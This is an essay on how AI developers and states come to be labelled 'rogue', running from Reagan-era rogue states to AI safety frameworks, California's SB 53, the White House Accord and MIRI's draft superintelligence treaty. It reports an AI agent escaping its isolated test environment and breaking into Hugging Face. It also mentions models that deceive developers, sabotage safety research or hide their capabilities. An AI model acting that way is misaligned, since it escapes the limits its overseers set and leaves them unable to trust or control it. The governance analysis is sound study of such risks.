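# Calling AI developers or countries rogue: how standards of responsible development are set and enforced

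## What it means to call an AI developer or a country rogue

In AI governance, a rogue developer or state is a company or country that others publicly treat as outside the accepted rules of AI development, and therefore as open to penalties or exclusion. Companies, governments and campaign groups have all written such rules and use them to accuse particular developers and countries of recklessness or malice. They seldom use the word "rogue". Government officials are more likely to speak of a "supply chain risk" or a "malicious" actor, and campaign groups are more likely to publish a failing safety grade or an open letter. These are all labels, meaning public judgements that a developer or state is irresponsible.

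"Rogue" has another, more familiar meaning in AI. "Rogue AI" usually means a system that escapes the control of those responsible for it, for instance by copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown. The remedies for that are largely technical. A rogue developer, however, may have full control of its systems, and the complaint is about what its managers chose to do. Though a careless developer is a likely source of an uncontrolled system, disputes over rogue developers and states are about rules, evidence and authority, and they have a long precedent in diplomacy.

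Most of the accusations concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Many of its developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Governments use export controls to limit who abroad can buy or access technology such as AI chips. A common charge against foreign laboratories is unauthorised distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission.

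### From "outlaw states" to "states of concern" and back

In the 1970s, some political scientists used the term "pariah states" for Israel, South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea, all of which sought nuclear weapons. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders (2006) points out in *Setting Boundaries* that the term described these countries' predicament rather than a policy of casting them out. All but South Africa were American allies with hostile neighbours.

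President Ronald Reagan turned this kind of language into an accusation. In July 1985, just after a hostage crisis in Beirut, he said that Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua made up a "confederation of terrorist states" (Reagan, 1985, *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the American Bar Association*). He called them "outlaw states" and likened terrorists to pirates, whom the law treats as enemies of all mankind. He also said that these governments were committing acts of war, against which the United States had a right to defend itself, so the label also indicated what the United States might do next. *Rogue States*, by the historian Matthew Frakes, traces the idea from the early Reagan years to the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, as a new basis for American security policy while the Cold War order broke up.

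The term "rogue state" was slow to catch on. Saunders found it once in the Congressional Record for 1987 and 77 times for 1999. She cites the defence analyst Michael Klare's explanation that American planners lost their main adversary when the Soviet Union collapsed. In Klare's account, a class of small, dangerous states then filled what Senator Sam Nunn called a "threat blank", which helped to justify the defence budget. The idea became official policy under President Bill Clinton. Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake (1994), argued in the Foreign Affairs article *Confronting Backlash States* that the United States had to contain and eventually transform the regimes in Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya.

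On 19 June 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told a radio interviewer that the countries the United States had called rogue states were now "states of concern". The U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000) quotes her spokesman, Richard Boucher, calling the new term "more a change in our description of things" than a change in what the government was doing. He confirmed that all the former rogue states were states of concern, but would not say how many there were. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Discussions Continue to Backdrop of 'Rogue State' Debate* (2000) quotes an unnamed official, who was more open about the motive, on the awkwardness of "calling them rogues one minute" and asking them to be reasonable the next.

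George W. Bush's administration soon dropped the new term and went back to "rogue state", and in January 2002 Bush called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil". In 2019 Vice President Mike Pence was still warning American ambassadors about a "wolf pack of rogue states", according to Army Times' *Pence channels his inner Bush with wolf pack of rogue states comments* (2019).

### The criteria and how officials applied them

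Sources disagreed on how many rogue states there were. Lake named five. The security scholar Wyn Bowen listed four in *Rogue States* (2000), leaving out Cuba. The Japan Times' *Suddenly no more rogues* (2000) listed seven, adding Sudan and Syria to Lake's five. Those seven were the countries then on the State Department's legal list of terrorism sponsors, so the newspaper seems to have mistaken that list for the looser political one.

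The criteria varied as well. Saunders names the two that officials invoked most often: support for terrorism and the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. An encyclopedia article, American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, has four, the others being severe abuse of a state's own citizens and strident criticism of the United States. The fullest official list is in a chapter of the 2002 National Security Strategy, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. There, rogue states:

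- brutalise their own people and squander national resources for the rulers' gain;
- disregard international law, threaten their neighbours and violate treaties they have joined;
- are determined to acquire weapons of mass destruction, to use as threats or for aggression;
- sponsor terrorism around the world;
- reject basic human values and hate the United States.

The last of these, hatred of the United States, is an odd offence to list because it is an attitude towards the country making the judgement. The other four describe conduct that an outsider could at least try to check. A friendly government with the same record on those four points would not count as rogue.

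Critics have long said that American officials apply the "rogue state" label selectively. The Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive, Claims Author of New Book* summarises a book-length study of the policy by Robert Litwak, a former National Security Council official. Litwak judged that Cuba was neither developing weapons of mass destruction nor supporting terrorism, but was called a rogue state because Cuban-American voters had political influence. Pakistan and Syria had links to terrorism, but in his account they escaped the label because Washington needed their help in South Asia and the Middle East. *Hollywood Style*, a 1985 leading article in the British magazine The Spectator, called Reagan's original list "absurdly selective" because it included Nicaragua and North Korea, which were not on the State Department's list of terrorism sponsors, and left out Syria,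 which was. Reagan had said that his list was not complete. After Pence's speech, a commentator in The American Conservative asked when officials would start talking about Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Israel in the same way.

Officials applied the label selectively, but not without basis. Saunders quotes Litwak's concession that, Cuba aside, it was "rooted in tangible external behavior of concern". On this account, officials mostly erred by leaving out friendly states that deserved the label, and Cuba was the only state they wrongly included.

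Caprioli and Trumbore (2005), in *Rhetoric versus Reality*, statistically compared rogue states' record in armed disputes with that of the rest of the world. They counted as rogues the states that policymakers had consistently described that way since 1980, together with others that met the stated criteria. As a group, these states were no more likely than others to become involved in armed disputes, to start military action or to use force first. This undercuts the assumption that rogue states are unusually aggressive towards other states, but it does not bear on terrorism or weapons programmes, which were the main charges against them.

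American allies were not persuaded by the idea of a rogue state. Eric Rouleau, a former French ambassador, wrote in 1995 that it had "no equivalent in the French political vocabulary", and several European governments kept up ties with the countries concerned. In 1996 Congress passed two laws that allowed sanctions on foreign companies dealing with Cuba, Iran or Libya. This led to a trade dispute with the European Union, and Clinton eventually waived the penalties. Saunders takes this as evidence that even the most powerful state could promote a definition of acceptable conduct without getting its allies to accept it.

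### The four parts of a label

Saunders observes that a club needs criteria for membership, and some way of setting them, before it can expel anyone. The same applies to labels in general, and any label of this kind has four parts. North Korea's place on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism is a convenient example because all four are documented.

1. A standard, which is the rule or norm at issue. (A norm is a shared expectation about how developers or states should behave, whether or not it is law.) In North Korea's case the standard came from a statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979: has the government repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism?
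2. A finding that particular conduct breached the standard. The United States made that finding in January 1988, two months after North Korean agents blew up a South Korean airliner.
3. A body that makes the finding. The Act gave the decision to the Secretary of State, and no foreign government had a vote.
4. A consequence. The listing obliged the United States to vote against World Bank and International Monetary Fund loans to North Korea. Counter-terrorism and non-proliferation controls also barred exports of military and dual-use goods and most kinds of American aid.

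When the label is just "rogue", most of these parts are poorly defined. The standard had anywhere from two to five criteria. The finding might be a paragraph in a speech, the body that made it was whoever gave the speech, and no fixed consequence followed.

North Korea's history also shows that what American officials called a country was not a reliable guide to whether it was on the list. In July 1985 the president called North Korea an "outlaw" in an address, but it was not on the list. In June 2000 the State Department stopped calling it a rogue, yet it stayed on the list, and Boucher told reporters that the rule on World Bank and IMF votes would therefore continue. On the same day the government eased separate trade restrictions, many of them under the Trading With the Enemy Act, in return for a pause in missile tests.

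When an AI developer is called rogue, it also helps to know whether the dispute is about the standard, the evidence of a breach, or enforcement. Someone who accuses a company of ignoring its own safety framework can point to a written standard but may have no body to complain to. A government enforcing export controls already has an enforcement body and penalties, so its opponents will dispute the standard or the evidence instead.

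### Rivals, non-signatories and lawbreakers

A rival competes for power, markets or a technical lead, which breaks no rule. Pence separated rivals from rogues when he placed rogue states "beyond our global competitors". In its 2002 strategy, the White House distinguished them by their attitude to risk. It described the Soviet Union as a "status quo, risk-averse adversary" that the threat of retaliation could deter, and the leaders of rogue states as gamblers who were less likely to be deterred. Calling a state rogue was therefore partly a prediction that ordinary deterrence would fail, and the White House used that prediction to argue for acting first. Officials have not always kept to the distinction. In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called China, a rival by any definition, a "rogue actor".

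A non-party, often loosely called a non-signatory, is a state that has not joined a treaty. Treaties bind the states that accept them, so staying out is normally lawful. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their weapons programmes did not breach it. North Korea joined in 1985 and breached the treaty by pursuing its programme while still a party. The White House's list of rogue-state attributes also limits treaty violations to treaties "to which they are party". Anyone who calls a non-party rogue must also argue that some limits apply to everyone, whether or not they have agreed to them. The same applies to calling a company rogue when it has never signed a voluntary pledge that its competitors have signed.

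To call an AI developer or a country rogue is to judge the actor as a whole and argue for excluding it. An accusation of lawbreaking is narrower. A company fined for mishandling data is punished for that specific breach and can go on trading, and nobody need conclude anything about its character. An actor can also be called rogue without breaking a law, which matters in AI because many of the standards are promises that companies wrote for themselves.

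### Informal labels and designations

A designation is a label with legal effects that a government applies under a statute. North Korea's listing and the Pentagon's decision to name the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk were both designations. Any other label, such as a president's insult or a campaign group's report card, is informal.

Defenders and critics of informal labels agree that they work by persuasion. The Washington Institute's *Classifying Evil* argues that words such as "rogue" and "outlaw" can help to mobilise democratic publics against real dangers. Bowen, who was glad to see "rogue" dropped, describes it as a stigma that officials used to win support for their policies at home and abroad. Anyone may apply or ignore such a label. Albright was able to retire "rogue" in a radio interview, and her spokesman could date the change only to "over the past few months". An informal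 label can fairly be judged by whether it is accurate, whether the people who use it also apply it to their friends, and whether anyone else accepts it. It would be too much to require a hearing and an appeal before a campaign group may criticise a company.

An exporter must comply with a ban that follows from a designation even if it doubts the evidence. The official who signs the designation must therefore meet a higher standard than a critic. The official needs a legal power that covers the case and evidence in proportion to the penalty, and should give the target some chance to answer and a known way off the list. Legal designations can still be applied unevenly. Cuba was on the terrorism list in 2000 and was also named in Lake's article, and Litwak's objection applies to both.

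Informal labels can do harm even though they have no legal force. Litwak found that once officials had called a country a rogue, they could hardly pursue any policy except containment and isolation without political damage. In his account, the Clinton administration's own use of the label hindered its attempts at limited engagement with North Korea and an opening to Iran. Whether isolation worked on North Korea, Iran or Libya is a separate question.

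## First view: published standards and outside pressure can hold developers to account

The mildest way of dealing with irresponsible AI developers relies on published rules and outside pressure. Companies write down how they will keep their models safe, outsiders check whether they do, and governments later turn the more useful practices into law. Campaign groups add pressure by grading companies, as the Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. Supporters rarely want to exclude anyone. They see a careless company as having fallen behind, and they expect criticism, competition and eventually fines to make it catch up.

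Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can spread good safety practice, though the usual worry is that it leads companies to cut corners. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that gains staff or reputation from a visible safety measure puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the aim was "setting things up so that all of us can be the good guy". His example was research into how models work internally, which helped Anthropic to recruit. Other laboratories then set up their own teams, which benefited the field even though Anthropic lost an advantage.

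Safety frameworks spread in a similar way. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Amodei presented Anthropic's as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. The sequence fits his theory but does not prove it, since governments were also pressing companies to publish such policies. Britain, for example, had asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

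In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed that each developer state which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR hoped this would appeal to people who disagreed about the risk. Those who feared a catastrophe would get a promise to stop, while those who thought the fear premature would give up little, since a company would have to stop only if tests showed that a model had the dangerous ability.

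Other supporters want to give companies a legal reason to take part. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be optional, but a developer that met the certifier's heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing its models. Several certifiers would compete on cost and on how they check developers, and the government would supervise them to stop them from competing to be lenient. Ball argued that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He also thought frontier AI suited this kind of oversight because only a few firms build it and their practices tend to become the benchmark for everyone else.

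### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. In February 2026 the company applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The process has five steps.

1. The framework names the dangers it covers. OpenAI's tracks three: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement.
2. For each danger it sets a capability threshold. A model counts as "high" in cybersecurity if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help. There is a further level, "critical", for abilities that would open up entirely new routes to severe harm.
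3. The company tests the model against the threshold. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests include exercises in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text, and simulated networks that it has to attack from start to finish.
4. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that under the framework OpenAI will not release a model with a "high" rating until it has put safeguards in place. At "critical", it also needs them during development.
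5. Someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, senior managers decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. In its safety report, OpenAI was more guarded, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold and was treating the model as "high" as a precaution. OpenAI then released the model with safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to its more advanced abilities, and a system for finding and acting against misuse.

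Testing is the weakest of these steps. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that changing a test's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way in which a model might do harm. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes a biology quiz may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. When results are ambiguous, a company's employees therefore have a good deal of freedom to decide whether the company's own threshold applies.

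### From voluntary promises to law

Over three years, governments turned parts of this practice into joint commitments and then into law. The main instruments differ most in what happens to a company that breaks the rules or does not join.

| Instrument | What counts as a breach | Who checks | Maximum penalty | A company that does not join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publishing no safety framework, or not following it | Nobody with formal authority | None | No consequence |
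| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (2025) | Breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the Code offers one way to meet | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Act still applies, and the company must show compliance in another way |
| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Publishing no framework, not following it, making false statements about it, or not reporting a serious incident | The Attorney General, while the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | $1 million per violation | Large developers cannot opt out |
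| New York's RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Broadly as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, while the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Large developers cannot opt out |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Not setting up the promised controls and audits | The company's own safety team, an auditor it hires, and a committee of its board | None | No consequence |

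The earliest pledges were short and general. In 2023 fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The second group to sign, of eight companies, promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, according to a White House fact sheet (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

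Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. That is a fair result for a promise with no penalty, and probably the best evidence for the "race to the top". Still, eight signatories had apparently not published a framework, the one commitment anyone could easily check, and they faced no formal consequences. Later summits did not build on the Seoul promises. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reported, whereas the Bletchley declaration of 2023 had focused heavily on safety.

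The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to fulfil these duties. Companies that sign it must assess and limit severe risks and report serious incidents, but each decides for itself how much risk to accept. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed.

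Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the rules on copyright. Neither company broke the law. They resemble states that stay out of a treaty, except that the AI Act still binds them. The Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information, which it can make without calling those companies irresponsible.

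California's law succeeds a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then set up an expert group, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as a pared-down version of the vetoed bill. It applies in full to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies write their own frameworks, and under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that violates its own framework is liable to a civil penalty. The law thus makes enforceable a promise that was voluntary in Seoul, though only the Attorney General may sue.

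Legislators weakened SB 53, which Anthropic supported, before they passed it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally became confidential. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it under that heading only if someone dies or is injured.

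Similarly, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after legislators accepted a text much closer to California's, with penalties a tenth as large. However, New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

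The federal government has kept to voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke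 in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The Accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee. An outsider can check most of this, which is an improvement on the original text. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Avani Desai, whose firm sells audits of this kind, saw another gap and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

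A separate federal review of new models before release is also voluntary. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense* reports that the review exempts developers of open models, which anyone can download, and that the government has not published the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has ignored them.

### Enforcement so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the framework called for these safeguards in models with high cybersecurity risk, to guard against models deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and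 that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It also admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it released with the model.

A small campaign group was able to point to a specific sentence and law, which would have been impossible two years earlier. But OpenAI wrote both the sentence and the clarification.

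State attorneys general took a more public stand after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the agent, which ran on two of the company's most advanced models. In a joint letter of 4 August, the state attorneys general (2026) noted that the test environment should have had no internet access, and that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. They accused the company of "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" and promised "decisive action".

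California opened a formal investigation that month. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records that the state served a subpoena on 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the Accord in Washington. The state sued on 15 November. California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal claim that a prosecutor can use without an AI law.

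The lawsuit is the most serious attempt yet to hold a frontier developer to account for its safety practices, and it partly supports the first view. Prosecutors could test the company's conduct against its public statements about safety. But they sued only after a model had broken into another company's systems, which safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

The penalties in the new state laws are also small. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers in full, and far less for OpenAI. The European maximum of 3% would be a substantial loss, but the Commission has been able to impose it on developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it will.

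### Whether the leading companies write rules they already meet

Critics object that the leading companies shape these standards to suit themselves, and the Accord's history gives them evidence. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to The Next Web's *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), he circulated the draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support for it. Fourteen months earlier, Meta had refused to sign the European Code, which was backed by a law and fines, unlike the agreement Meta went on to draft.

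People also move between the groups that write the rules and the companies that must follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should apply SB 53, lists its contributors' current employers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind California's approach, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, the advocate of private certification, is now at OpenAI. The group that designs these standards is small and close to the industry, though this does not make Cuéllar's or Ball's arguments wrong.

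Some critics also complain that strict rules help the leading companies by burdening everyone else. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might partly reflect a wish to prevent catastrophe but could also hinder competitors. This complaint is fairly weak against the current version of SB 53, because most of the law's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger if legislators lowered that threshold or added expensive tests.

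Supporters reply that companies' existing practice is the best available source of workable rules. Microsoft takes roughly this position. Its chief executive attended the lunch at which the other companies agreed on the Accord, but Microsoft did not sign. Two months later, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It said that governments should build on the standards emerging in industry while keeping authority over the requirements. Microsoft thus wanted a stricter rule than the signatories had accepted, which suggests that not signing is poor evidence of recklessness.

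Some of the companies were also not fully meeting the rules when they signed them. The Accord says they should ensure their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A rule that requires nothing new when a company writes it can also become a burden later. OpenAI published its threshold for cyberattacks before any of its models had reached it. When one did, the company had to add safeguards and publicly defend its reading of the text.

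This reply works only if the company cannot easily change the text. SB 53 allows a developer to rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and some companies have already weakened their promises to pause development. So far, American law has mostly made it risky to break a published promise or lie about it, without setting a minimum for what the promise must contain. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems.

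The state laws may not last long enough for that. A White House proposal, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. Congress has not enacted it. If it did, the rules in California, New York and Illinois could lose their force, and American developers would be left with the Accord, older laws such as public nuisance, and the promises in their own frameworks.

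## Second view: a few limits must be enforced against everyone, if necessary by force

Companies face no formal penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments, and the White House Accord commits only the companies that signed it. Supporters of a second view can tolerate this for most AI, but not for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They want a few limits on its development enforced against every country, by force as a last resort. They consider any state that crosses those limits rogue, even if it never agreed to them.

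Their argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape its developers' control.
2. It could then kill or disempower people everywhere, and nobody would get a second attempt.
3. If cautious developers stop, less cautious ones will carry on and catch up.
4. A coalition of states can detect such projects and stop them.
5. Stopping them, even by force, is less dangerous than letting them finish.

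If the danger is global and irreversible, a single holdout can defeat the rule, and voluntary norms always allow holdouts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the rule elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

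Many people accept the danger without accepting the use of force. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, though he favours a "race to the top". Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk enough to justify a halt, but that risk alone doesn't justify an airstrike. A government ordering one would also have to believe that the targeted project could produce a superintelligence, and that the attack would stop it without starting a worse war. The case for force therefore depends heavily on the claims about detection and the relative danger of war.

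### From the "rogue datacenter" to a draft treaty

The phrase "rogue datacenter" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In a 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap as training methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

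The country where the "rogue" building stands may not have broken any promise. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the article's proposal went well beyond an enforceable treaty, because Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed it.

Two attempts to put the idea into treaty language appeared in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was published in September on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The longer report by Scher and colleagues at MIRI followed in November. Both have the same limits on training and nearly the same provisions on force, but they give power to different bodies.

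The September sketch would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten members would be elected. The council could order an inspection by simple majority. In the November report, the council has two members, the United States and China. It could admit others and would act only by consensus. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who leads in AI. They offer the text as an illustration, say they are not experts in international law, and concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

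### How the draft treats violators and outsiders

Article IV of the November draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. The limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes "systemic risk", and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that about 30 models had passed that higher level by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence, so an accuser would have to prove how much computing a developer used but not what the developer intended.

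Under Articles I and V, only parties to the agreement could own AI chips in quantities that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Within 120 days, each party would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips and move it into a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many companies and universities but few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

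Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to a non-party. They would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, a category that includes smartphone processors. Non-parties could still rent computing power from monitored facilities, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could end that access too. Article VIII would stop citizens and companies of member states from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere. In a separate reply to critics, MIRI recommends banning imports of AI services from non-parties, so that firms there could not undercut those that pay to comply.

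A party that suspected another of cheating would use the dispute procedure in Article XI of the draft. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the council could examine the evidence and order an inspection. If it found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

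Article XII sets out those actions. A party could take them against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if it had "credible evidence" that the target was developing superintelligence or about to start. Except in an emergency, the party would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military action. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other parties would agree not to treat the attack as aggression. The September sketch also has these rules, in its own *Article XII*.

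Any party could act without first getting the council's permission, so a single government could decide both that the evidence was credible and that other methods had failed. The council would review the action afterwards.

Leaving the agreement would not end these obligations. Under Article XV, a departing state would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

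### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, also expect states to use force, but the offence in their account is a bid for dominance. A state that races to build a superintelligence endangers its rivals if it loses control of it, and could dominate them if it keeps control. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, and each state holds back because it expects the others to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

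Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and study its facilities.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil a training run, for instance by tampering with data or making chips fail more often.
3. A state openly attacks a data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks the data centre or power plant physically.
5. It attacks many data centres, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

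No state has to sign anything for this to work. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is already the default, because data centres are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would ban and nobody could verify it. But they recommend formal understandings between rivals to keep the standoff stable, such as a promise not to fortify data centres.

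They use the term "rogue actors" only for weaker players, the "terrorist groups and small pariah states" that they say the great powers should prevent from getting any AI chips. They treat a superpower that bids for dominance as a rival to deter, even though its project would be far more dangerous than anything a pariah state could build. Their main example is a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, to which they say China would respond. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a superpower and a small state that crossed the same limit would commit the same offence.

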